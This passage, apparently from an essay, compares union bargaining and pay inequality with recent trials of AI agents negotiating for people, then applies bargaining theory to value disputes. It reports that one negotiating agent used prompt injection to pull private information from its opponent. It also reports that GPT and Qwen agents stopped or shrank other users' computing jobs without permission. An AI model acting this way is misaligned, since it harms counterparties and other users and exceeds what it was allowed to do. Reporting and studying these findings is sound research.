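| All workplaces | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Banking and finance | +6.0 | +2.4 |
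| Manufacturing | No clear change | +1.3 |

Terms other than wages made up about 45 percent of the total gain the unions won, and nearly all of the gain in manufacturing came from these terms. Employment did not fall. Pay also became slightly more equal. The gap between the 90th percentile and the median shrank by 1.5 log points, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles shrank by 1.2, so all of the narrowing was in the upper half, as in the American data on workers with and without agreements.

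Most of the gain in other terms came from help with costs such as food, childcare and transport, and from rules on how wages are paid, such as advances. Unions also gave up clauses worth a total of 1.0 log point, including some on leave. The package was still an improvement for the average worker, but women value leave more than men do, so some women may have lost out. Lagos's estimates cannot show whether they did, because they use a single value of each clause for all workers.

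Some of the gains also went to different people. When jobs improved, employers kept and attracted more workers with college degrees. Lagos thinks some people outside these firms, such as those in informal jobs, probably ended up worse off.

### When pay divides the members

Unions may also turn to non-wage terms because pay is too divisive. In the experiment by Biasi and colleagues, when workers had unequal prospects elsewhere, union organisers were more likely to build a campaign around non-wage terms and about a quarter less likely to tell workers what other employers paid. American contracts also emphasise non-wage terms more in industries where pay is more unequal, although this does not prove that inequality is the cause.

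This strategy can hold a group together, but it leaves the pay gaps in place. It also works only if members agree more about the other terms than about pay, and the Brazilian evidence shows that men and women often do not.

Some members may also gain more than others from the pay a union wins. Comparing Brazilian unions, Derenoncourt, Gerard and colleagues (2026) find that the average union widens pay gaps between workers with different levels of education, although unions that win unusually high pay narrow them. After a national right-to-work law let workers stop paying for a union, even those unions lost support if they had won much more for some groups than for others.

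### Worse terms for newcomers

Two-tier contracts are the clearest case of a group agreement that makes pay less equal among the people it covers. They give new workers lower pay or benefits than existing staff get for the same work. The United Auto Workers (UAW) accepted this arrangement as Detroit's carmakers neared financial collapse. Davidson (2011) reported for Michigan Public that new workers earned about half as much as existing ones. In These Times' *Two Tier System Remains in UAW Deal With Ford* reports that Ford's lower tier started at $15.50 an hour, with shorter holidays and smaller pension contributions. Wage figures alone would therefore understate the gap.

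If the lower tier under such a contract earns exactly half as much as the upper tier, the gap between them is 0.69 in log wages. By the variance formula from the first section, this gap adds p(1 − p) × 0.69² to the variance, where p is the share of workers in the lower tier, which rises as older workers leave.

| Share of workers in the lower tier | Addition to the variance of log wages |
|---|---|
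| 4% (General Motors before its 2011 contract) | 0.02 |
| 25% (the most that contract could lead to) | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0 |

As with partial union coverage, the spread is widest at the halfway point. If the system lasted long enough, everyone would again earn the same, but at half the old wage.

A union can agree to such a contract because future workers cannot vote on it. An expert quoted in WorldatWork's *UAW Contract Will Eliminate the 'Two-Tiered' Pay System* says that unions try to reverse the tiers once lower-tier workers have gained numbers and power. The carmakers' tiers dated from 2007, and a later UAW contract set out to end them.

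Until then, the two groups have to share a union. Time's *Is a Two-Tier Wage System Sowing UAW Division?* describes lower-paid workers who wanted older colleagues to retire so they could move up. Higher-paid workers resented lower-paid ones at a former Delphi car-parts plant in Rochester, New York, where members voted in 2007 for a contract that made concessions but gave the 700 lower-tier workers a raise of about a dollar an hour.

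These are accounts of particular contracts, so they do not show what would have happened without a union. The carmakers might have cut everyone's pay, closed more plants or offered new hires less anyway. Still, the tiers widened pay differences compared with a single pay scale, and the new hires who were paid less had no say in the deal.

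## Trials of AI agents that negotiate for people

Several research groups have run markets and negotiations in which AI agents act for people. Nearly all of these trials give each person a separate agent, so they are evidence about personal rather than group delegates. People who bargain for themselves differ in how willing they are to ask for more, how skilled and informed they are, and what alternatives they have if talks fail. Agents could make up for some of these differences, but they could also add new ones if some people have better agents or write better instructions.

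### A market run by Claude

In December 2025, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee received $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

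Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't learn about this difference until after the final survey. The random assignment let Anthropic measure what a better agent was worth.

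| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Probability of so large a difference by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.2 | 38% |

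The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so two or three dollars per item is a lot. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. Much of this $5.55 gap probably arose because the two kinds of pair traded different things, since the buyer's model changed the price of the same item by only $2.45. Anthropic adds that even the same-item estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

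Anthropic compares the two models' average results but not how unequally the gains were spread across the 69 people. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 2.8 sales and 2.8 purchases per person in each market. With an advantage of $2.68 per sale and $2.45 per purchase, a person with Opus would end each market roughly $14.50 ahead of a similar person with Haiku, before counting any benefit from the extra deals.

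This gap appears only when some people have better agents than others. By the same estimates, an item sells for just 23 cents more between two Opus agents than between two Haiku agents, because the advantages of a better seller and a better buyer almost cancel out. Giving everyone the same model, whichever it was, would therefore remove this source of unequal prices.

The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They chose after seeing the results of all four markets, so someone who saw only one result would find it even harder to tell that their agent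 had done badly.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and could be due to chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay less. The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. They were also colleagues who had volunteered, and at least one cared more about seeming nice than getting a good price, so strangers might behave differently.

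### Weaker agents in a simulated shop

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied unequal agents without human participants. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had a language model estimate the seller's cost for each. One agent then tried to buy each product for as little as possible within a budget, while another tried to sell it for as much as possible. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the cost.

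Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, as the strong agent. They compared the 39 negotiations in which every pair of models in the table reached a deal. The table omits one weak model, whose results lay between those of the other two.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average price compared with two strong agents |
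|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |

Sellers lost more money than buyers did by having a weak agent. One likely reason is that two strong agents settled close to the retail price, so a buyer with a weak agent had little discount to lose. A buyer who paid the full retail price would have paid only about 6.5 percent more than a buyer with a strong agent.

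Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as the loss in sellers' earnings, but it measures the sale price, and profits would fall by a larger percentage. If a product cost the seller $75 and two strong agents would have agreed on $100, a price 14 percent lower would cut the seller's profit from $25 to $11. The most expensive homes also weigh heavily in these averages, because Zhu and colleagues calculated them in dollars.

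The buyer's budget mattered too. Agents with small budgets won discounts up to 9 percentage points larger than agents with generous ones, although all were told to get the lowest price. Agents tended to accept the seller's offer once they could afford it. Workers with more to fall back on, by contrast, usually get a better deal in the labour market. The agents' behaviour would narrow differences between richer and poorer clients, but only because agents with generous budgets stopped pushing for a lower price.

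The weakest models sometimes agreed to prices above the client's budget, most often when that budget was low. Qwen2.5-7B did this in about 12 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in about 6 percent, and the stronger models in 3 percent or fewer. People who can afford only a cheap agent might therefore exceed their budgets as well as get worse prices.

These models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of the same Qwen model and found that the larger versions generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. That result may hold for longer, since it depends on relative ability. But the trial had no human negotiators, so it cannot show whether AI agents produce more unequal outcomes than people do.

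### People who write better instructions

Agents based on the same model can differ if their users give them different instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied this through a competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which people submitted prompts, or written instructions, for negotiating agents. The agents then met in more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as job and rental contracts, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), *未来买东西不用自己砍价？*.

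Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth was an important predictor of success, including how often agents reached a deal. Dominance helped agents claim more for themselves in the deals they made, but had no significant effect on other outcomes. A person whose prompt was both friendly and assertive might therefore do better than someone whose prompt was only friendly or only assertive. However, warmth itself may not have caused the success, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways.

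Some agents also used tactics that would not work on a person. In one negotiation, an agent tried to make its opponent reveal private information through prompt injection, which means hiding a command in a message so that the other agent will obey it. If some agents resist such tactics better than others, their clients will keep an advantage even when both sides argue equally well.

### Comparing the spread with and without AI

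One study directly compares the spread of outcomes under AI agents with the spread when people negotiate for themselves. Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, used the sale of a second-hand Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get the same car from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them created $4,000 to share. If b is the seller's bargaining weight, the price is

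18,000 + 4,000b.

Everyone in a given role had the same fallback, and every pair had the same gains to divide. Differences between completed deals therefore came only from b, the weight in the wage formula that a good representative should be able to equalise. A seller with a weight of 0.25 would get $19,000, and one with a weight of 0.75 would get $21,000. If the two sides did not agree, neither gained anything.

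Participants wrote two sets of instructions for an agent, one for buying a car and one for selling it. They could test these as often as they liked before their agents negotiated with other people's. In a comparison group, people haggled over the same car themselves, in real time, as either buyer or seller. All participants earned a bonus that depended on how much they gained.

The agents' results were not much more alike than the people's, which suggests that language models do not simply negotiate well for everyone. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* describes the spread under AI as, "if anything", greater. The difference between the groups may be small, so the safest reading is that the agents did not narrow the spread. The bonus was also low, at about $2 for someone who always split the gains evenly, so some people may have put little effort into their instructions.

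Some of the spread must be luck, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but the content of the prompts accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in outcomes. The writers' personal characteristics accounted for about 17 percent. Gender and personality helped predict the results even though the agents had no information about either. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goals, and found that some kinds of people had more of it than others.

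The people who did well with AI were not always those who did well without it. Some links between personal traits and results reversed when agents did the negotiating. A measure of spread would not show this change, because it can stay the same while winners and losers swap places. Someone who is too shy to haggle but writes clear instructions could gain a lot from an agent, and a confident talker could lose their advantage.

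### Whether the model or the instructions matter more

Imas and colleagues found that using better models made little difference. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the model mattered more than instructions to bargain hard, a result Anthropic acknowledges is somewhat at odds with that of Imas and colleagues.

The results may differ because of who wrote the prompts. In the car study, each participant wrote a full strategy, so the agent's performance depended on that person's skill at writing instructions. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people and used their answers to shape the prompts, which probably removed much of the effect of this skill. Anthropic also tested only one kind of instruction, whether to bargain aggressively. If this explanation is right, an agent that asks its client good questions could reduce the inequality caused by differences in prompting skill, but not the inequality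 caused by some people having a worse model.

A later experiment provides more evidence that the model matters. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

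The main weakness of these markets was how little the agents knew about their clients. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often the agent put a pair of books in the same order as its client. The agents did so for 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. An agent may therefore bargain well for something its client doesn't especially want. People whose tastes are harder to describe in a short chat would probably lose the most.

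According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better than others. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their clients had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one. So separate agents can narrow differences between people without a group delegate, but here the clients of the generous agents got books they wanted less. Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers reconcile a client's interests with a fair result.

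### One agent each or one for everyone

The closest test of personal delegates against a group delegate is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which studied groups of simulated users who had to share something scarce. In some runs, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In others, a single agent, the coordinator, received every user's request. Neither setup involved bargaining with an outside party.

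The trials used four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers wanted to add their changes to a shared program before a deadline, with too little time to test them all. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. In the fourth, a group placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one member had a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

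| Setting and measure | Separate agents, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Separate agents, Sonnet 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Program changes: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and the other patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

(Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are also Anthropic models.) In the fourth setting, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

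Separate agents failed for several reasons. In large groups, many never acted. When 16 researchers shared the computing budget, only 10 percent of Sonnet 5 agents did anything, compared with 66 percent in groups of four. In the food and travel tasks, the person's request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the request arrived.

Better rules removed some of these problems. In the clinic, stricter instructions on booking urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator. With four or eight researchers, separate agents also beat the coordinator once they had a leader that ranked jobs by value. The coordinators did not get the same extra instructions, so these results do not show that separate agents are better than an equally well-instructed coordinator.

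### What the group's result leaves out

Paliskara and colleagues mainly report how well the group did as a whole. They measure how evenly the results fell across users in only one setting, the computing budget, and only for groups of four. For this they use the Jain index. If x₁ to xₙ are the results of n users, it equals

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² ÷ [n(x₁² + … + xₙ²)].

The index is 1 when everyone does equally well, and 0.25 when only one of four users gets anything. Suppose four users each complete 60 percent of their work. If they instead complete 100, 100, 40 and 0 percent, the average is still 60 percent, but the index falls from 1 to 0.67. Halving everyone's result would not change the index, so it measures the spread independently of the group's total.

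Paliskara and colleagues chart the index for both a coordinator and separate agents, but they discuss only the differences between models and draw no conclusion about which arrangement is more equal. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. Paliskara and colleagues also leave out runs in which all four users got nothing, which could affect the comparison between arrangements if one failed completely more often.

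A better result for the group is not necessarily more equal. In the programming task, the coordinator handled changes almost exactly in order of value, while separate agents often did not. There was not enough time for every change, so the best plan was to drop the least valuable one, which left the person who had asked for it with nothing.

Separate agents sometimes helped the group at one user's expense too. When they shared the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same task. Opus 5 agents never interfered this way.

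The special requests roughly indicate who loses when separate agents coordinate badly. A user with an unusual need was much more likely to have it met by a coordinator than by separate agents, even when the need was medical. But Paliskara and colleagues scored only whether that request succeeded, not how satisfied the other users were, so this result cannot show which arrangement was more equal overall.

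### No test yet of bargaining against outsiders

No published trial appears to have compared personal delegates with a group delegate in bargaining against outsiders. In *Worse Together*, the users divide something among themselves, so there is no outside party, such as an employer, from whom they could win more by acting together. In Project Deal and the car study, participants do bargain with another side, but each has a separate agent.

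Other recent experiments also leave this question open. *Choose Your Agent* compares different kinds of AI help for individuals and reports that there is little experimental data on such help in negotiations between several parties. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and several language models play the same bargaining games. The models made cautious offers that other models usually accepted, while people proposed fair trades that others rejected more often. Both groups won about the same in total, but the totals don't show how evenly the players shared the winnings. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has agents bargain for firms in a supply chain and uses the theoretical play of ideal negotiators as its benchmark, not how much results vary between the firms.

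A direct test would have the same outside party bargain with many groups of people, each randomly assigned either a separate delegate for every member or one shared delegate. It would have to record each person's gain over their fallback, not just the group's total. It would also need to vary the sharing rule, because a group delegate, like the union in the three-worker example, could divide the same total among its members in very different ways.

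## Which effects carry over to bargaining over values

Collective agreements narrow pay differences in several ways, each of which depends on a condition that may not hold when AI delegates bargain over how the world should go.

| What narrows pay | Condition it needs | Does bargaining over values by AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| One able negotiator acts for everyone | People would otherwise negotiate with unequal skill | Not if everyone's delegate is equally able |
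| Members with poor fallbacks share in the gains of the rest | Fallbacks and resources are unequal | Yes, they remain unequal |
| A joint threat to withhold work | The other side can do without one member but not without all | Only where the group controls something others need |
| An egalitarian sharing rule | Members vote for it or agree to it in advance | Only if someone chooses such a rule |
| Standard pay scales | A common unit, such as dollars per hour | Not for moral aims |
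| Limits on exit | Leaving is costly or impossible | It depends on the contracts members sign |

### Equal skill, unequal starting points

If all delegates are equally able, people no longer get worse deals because they are shy, unskilled or badly informed, so a group delegate cannot help them overcome those disadvantages. Krier expects agents to become so cheap that rich and poor people will have equally good ones, as they already do with phones. He suggests that governments or charities pay for basic agents for people on low incomes until then. The comparison with phones may be too optimistic, because a slightly worse negotiator may do badly in one deal after another, which matters more than having a slightly worse phone. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

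People with equally able delegates would still bargain from unequal fallbacks. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Suppose he would accept anything above $1,000, the factory would pay up to $9,000, and the delegates split the difference. The farmer gets $5,000. A neighbour with savings, who would refuse anything below $5,000, gets $7,000 for the same right.

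Fallbacks also depend on the law. The law decides, for example, whether people who want quiet must pay their noisy neighbours or the neighbours must pay to make noise. Krier points out that bargaining works either way but that the starting right affects who ends up richer, and he wants democratic politics to settle these rights. The same applies to moral disputes. Opponents of factory farming would have to pay farmers to stop where it is legal, while farmers would have to pay for permission where it is banned.

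Forethought adds that if only a few people hold power, many moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. The timing of bargaining also matters, because people's wishes may become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Today, many people could get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining wishes may grow with the resources available.

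### Something to withhold

A strike works because an employer can manage without one worker but not without all of them. When a deal needs everyone's agreement, each party can already block it alone, and bargaining as a group may leave its members worse off.

In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how parties share gains, people can lose by merging into one party. The solution picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If three people must agree on how to divide 100 and have nothing to fall back on, each gets about 33. If two of them merge, they get 50 together, or 25 each. Chae and Heidhues reach a similar result in a more general model in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, where forming a coalition does not benefit its members in pure bargaining of this kind.

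Combining can help in other situations. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, the same economists show that two cable operators in separate markets can gain bargaining power over a broadcaster by combining.

A group can also gain by ending competition among its members. Suppose rich conservationists want a nature reserve in one of two valleys. The reserve is worth 100 to them, and the people of either valley would host it for as little as 10. If the valleys bargain separately, each can undercut the other, and the price falls towards 10. If they bargain together with a bargaining weight of one half, they get 55, which leaves 45 to share after the cost of hosting. This narrows the gap between the conservationists and the valleys, but only because the valleys have land that the conservationists want. A value community without land, money, votes or anything else that others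 need would gain no such power from a group delegate.

Withholding a trade leaves each side doing what it would have done anyway, whereas making a threat means committing to do something the other side considers worse than that. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Bob's moral concern weakens his position, even if his delegate is as good as hers. Forethought thinks that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. It is also unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides.

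### Who decides how members share

A majority of union members often gains when pay differences narrow, but people with different values have no similar reason to vote for equality. If 60 members of a group care about wilderness and 40 care about art, the 60 could vote to spend everything on wilderness, even if they were already better off than the 40. Forethought also warns that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly and the majority merely has no use for.

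An AI delegate for a group has no built-in members' vote, so someone has to write a rule for dividing what it wins among members or set up a vote. How members approve deals also affects the result. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that divide a fixed sum, where each group needs a certain share of its members to ratify the deal. A group that requires a larger majority wins more and divides it more equally, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Larger groups divide their winnings less equally.

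The threshold matters because the other side needs to please only enough members to approve the deal. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates this with the United States Senate. If a simple majority could ratify a treaty, Canada could offer one that was good for just 26 of the 50 states, but under a two-thirds rule it has to satisfy 34.

Sethi and Yoo also find that a group wins a smaller gain, and shares it less equally, when it lets a few members negotiate for everyone. The others know they cannot shape the deal, so they accept worse terms. A 1944 treaty with Mexico may be an example. The United States gained water from the Rio Grande that only Texas could use, and gave up water from the Colorado River that mostly went to Californian farmers. A senator from Texas chaired the committee that handled important parts of the negotiation.

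The negotiators in the model have interests of their own, while an AI delegate could in principle serve all members equally. But an AI that took its instructions mainly from a group's founders or most active members might favour those people, as the senator could favour Texas. Requiring most members to approve each deal would offer some protection.

### Joining and leaving

In the three-worker example, the union could not redistribute much from C if C was free to leave. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses the same problem for civilisations that cannot communicate but might cooperate because they reason alike. The Nash solution is sometimes unstable, meaning that some subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving.

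Whether any stable deal exists depends partly on how the remaining parties respond when someone leaves. Treutlein shows that there is always one if each party's benefits from the others' actions add up and anyone who leaves expects the worst from the rest, excluding deliberate threats. If the remaining parties instead do whatever is best for themselves, there may be no stable deal that improves on no cooperation. Two parties that cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

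AI could make it easier to leave a group. Krier imagines coalitions that form in a nanosecond and customers who switch agent providers at almost no cost. Members who could do better alone would then soon leave, and the group would have little left to redistribute.

AI could also make leaving a group harder, since Forethought expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. Such a contract would stop members from backing out once they learn they have been lucky. A group delegate might therefore narrow differences more than a union can, provided members sign before they know who would do well alone. The contract would also bind people who later changed their moral views.

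### When the other side is another community

Studies of wage spread do not measure what an employer's owners lose when they bargain with a union. When communities bargain with each other over values, the other side's losses matter because those people have values too.

Suppose one scale could measure everyone's satisfaction. Two people in one community score 30 and 50, and two in another score 50 and 70. Each community then appoints a delegate that shares everything equally among its members, but the second community's delegate has more power and wins 10 points per member from the first. Both members of the first community now score 30, and both members of the second score 70. The variance across all four people has doubled from 200 to 400, even though each community has become equal internally. As with union coverage, narrower gaps within groups can come with a wider gap between them.

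However, communities with different values can both gain from bargaining. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses the example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists to argue that two sides can usually gain from compromise unless their values are complete opposites. If each side has an even chance of winning total control, each gets 50 percent of what it wants on average, but one ends up with everything and the other with nothing. A compromise that gives each side 70 percent is better than that average for both and leaves no gap between them.

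Forethought suggests that such gains may be smallest between people whose views look most alike. For example, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, and nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Other views combine well. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might both accept a society whose members are blissful and wise.

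Forethought is less hopeful about views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If two such views each need resources for something very specific, a compromise can do little more than divide those resources. The initial distribution then largely determines how well each side does, regardless of who negotiates.

### Aims achieved for everyone at once

An end to factory farming satisfies everyone who wanted it, including those who contributed nothing, whereas a raise benefits only the worker who receives it. When members share an aim of this kind, they don't need a rule for dividing the gains, and individual and collective delegates produce the same spread of outcomes within the community.

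The type of delegate can still affect whether the community achieves its aim. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay up to $10 to save a forest, and saving it costs $5,000. Together they value the forest at twice its cost, but a delegate that cares only about its own client does best to let the others pay. A group delegate could collect $5 from everyone. Personal delegates could do the same if each promised to pay on condition that the others did. However, Paliskara and colleagues found that separate agents coordinated badly even when they could exchange messages.

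The number of delegates may also change how much the community gets. In an example of Treutlein's, two people have the same aim, a third has a different one, and cooperation creates one extra unit of benefit. If a share x of that unit goes to the common aim, both its supporters gain x and the third person gains 1 − x. With three personal delegates, the Nash solution maximizes x × x × (1 − x), so the common aim gets two-thirds. If the two supporters had one group delegate that counted as a single party, the solution would maximize x × (1 − x), and their aim would get only half.

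A weighted version of the Nash solution avoids this. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses it to model one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as bargainers. Each theory's gain is raised to the power of the probability the person assigns to that theory, so splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its probability changes nothing. If the exponents instead reflected how many people held each view, the common aim would get two-thirds under either arrangement. Group delegates would then need other communities to agree to count members and not just delegates.

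### An equal division that satisfies people less equally

Suppose A and B hold different views about how to use 100 units of land. A needs 20 units to be fully satisfied, and B needs all 100. Up to those points, each one's satisfaction rises in proportion to the land they get. Personal delegates agree on 20 units for A and 80 for B. A group delegate representing both follows a rule of equal shares.

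| | Personal delegates | Group delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Land for A | 20 | 50 |
| Land for B | 80 | 50 |
| Gap in land | 60 | 0 |
| A's satisfaction | 100% | 100% |
| B's satisfaction | 80% | 50% |
| Gap in satisfaction, percentage points | 20 | 50 |

The group delegate removes the gap in land but increases the gap in satisfaction, because A has no use for 30 of the units. A researcher who measured only land would reach the wrong conclusion, as would one who judged Brazilian women's jobs only by their wages.

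The rule of equal shares causes the wider gap, and a group delegate that knew what A and B wanted could follow a better rule. If A and B could trade afterwards, A would sell the spare land to B. The land would then be divided 20 to 80, but A would also have B's payment.

Forethought describes a similar division on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a future that fits common-sense morality, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even though their shares would be extremely unequal.

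Equal payments can also leave people with unequal gains. Suppose three of the homeowners in Krier's street would accept $2,000, $5,000 and $9,000, and the developer would pay up to $10,000 each. If equally able personal delegates split the difference with the developer, the owners get $6,000, $7,500 and $9,500. If the owners pool their delegates and all get $9,500, the gap between the highest and lowest payment falls from $3,500 to zero. But the owners' gains over the least they would have accepted are then $7,500, $4,500 and $500, so the gap in gains rises from $3,500 to $7,000.

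### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Unlike the owners, who can measure their gains in dollars, A and B have no common unit, so it is unclear whether A's full satisfaction is a greater or smaller good than 80 percent of B's. The Nash solution can select a deal even if this question is left open. Suppose each of them scores deals from 0 for no land to 1 for full satisfaction, and neither gets any land without a deal. Multiplying all of B's scores by ten would not change which deal is selected.

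| Land for A and B | Product of gains | Product with B's scores × 10 | Sum of gains | Sum with B's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

A change of scale multiplies every product by the same number, so 20 and 80 still has the highest product. But the change alters the ranking by sum, and 10 and 90 now has the highest sum. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) traces the Nash solution's independence of scale to a common assumption in utility theory, that "Sarah received more utility than Jordi did" is a meaningless statement.

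We can therefore use the Nash solution to predict or recommend a deal, but not to show whether the deal left people equally well off. It also misses some important differences in spread. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if two views value money in proportion to the amount, the Nash solution ranks an even split of a fund equal to a coin toss for all of it. Each side's average gain is the same either way, but after the toss one side has nothing.

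The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the land example, A would get about 17 units and B about 83, and each would be 83 percent satisfied. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to this solution than to Nash's. But Treutlein objects that in the three-person example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives a shared aim only half of the extra benefit, even when the aim's two supporters bargain separately.

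Another possibility is to measure what people would pay. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) shows that when two people bargain over one indivisible item, a rule that ignores scales has to treat them as if both valued the item at $50, however much each would really pay. If the scales are meaningful, the paper's approach leads instead to the utilitarian solution, which maximizes the total gain. But what people would pay also depends on how rich they are, so under this rule the wishes of the rich would count for more.

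Variance normalisation puts different views on a common scale without using money. It rescales each view's scores so that every view's scores have the same variance across all the options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this is the best way to give equally credible views an equal say. They propose it mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but think it may also help with comparisons between people.

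The percentages in the land example use a simpler method, which sets each view's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 100. MacAskill and colleagues reject this method because it gives too much influence to views that sort everything into right and wrong. Suppose one view forbids all lies, and under another, the value of an action depends on the happiness it produces, up to some limit. The method would treat one lie to a murderer as being as bad as the worst disaster possible under the second view.

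Variance normalisation would let us compare A's and B's satisfaction, but the result depends on which options we include. The next table shows each party's satisfaction divided by its standard deviation, which we calculate by treating every split in the stated range as equally likely. Zero means having no land.

| Splits that count | Standard deviation, A | Standard deviation, B | Result of 20 and 80 | Result of 50 and 50 |
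|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 0 to 100 units | 24 points | 29 points | A ahead by 1.4 | A ahead by 2.5 |
| A gets 0 to 50 units | 31 points | 14 points | B ahead by 2.3 | B ahead by 0.2 |

Equal division widens the gap in the first row, as it did with the percentages, but almost closes it in the second. MacAskill and colleagues would avoid such reversals by including every set of options that a decision-maker might face, not just those in one dispute. They accept that this is much harder to apply.

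The method also works poorly as a bargaining rule. Treutlein gives an example in which the outcome with the highest total on the normalised scales leaves one party worse off by 1 and the other better off by 3, compared with no deal. The first party would refuse. Variance normalisation is therefore more useful for measuring spread, or as a sharing rule in a group whose members have already committed to stay.

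### The case for personal delegates

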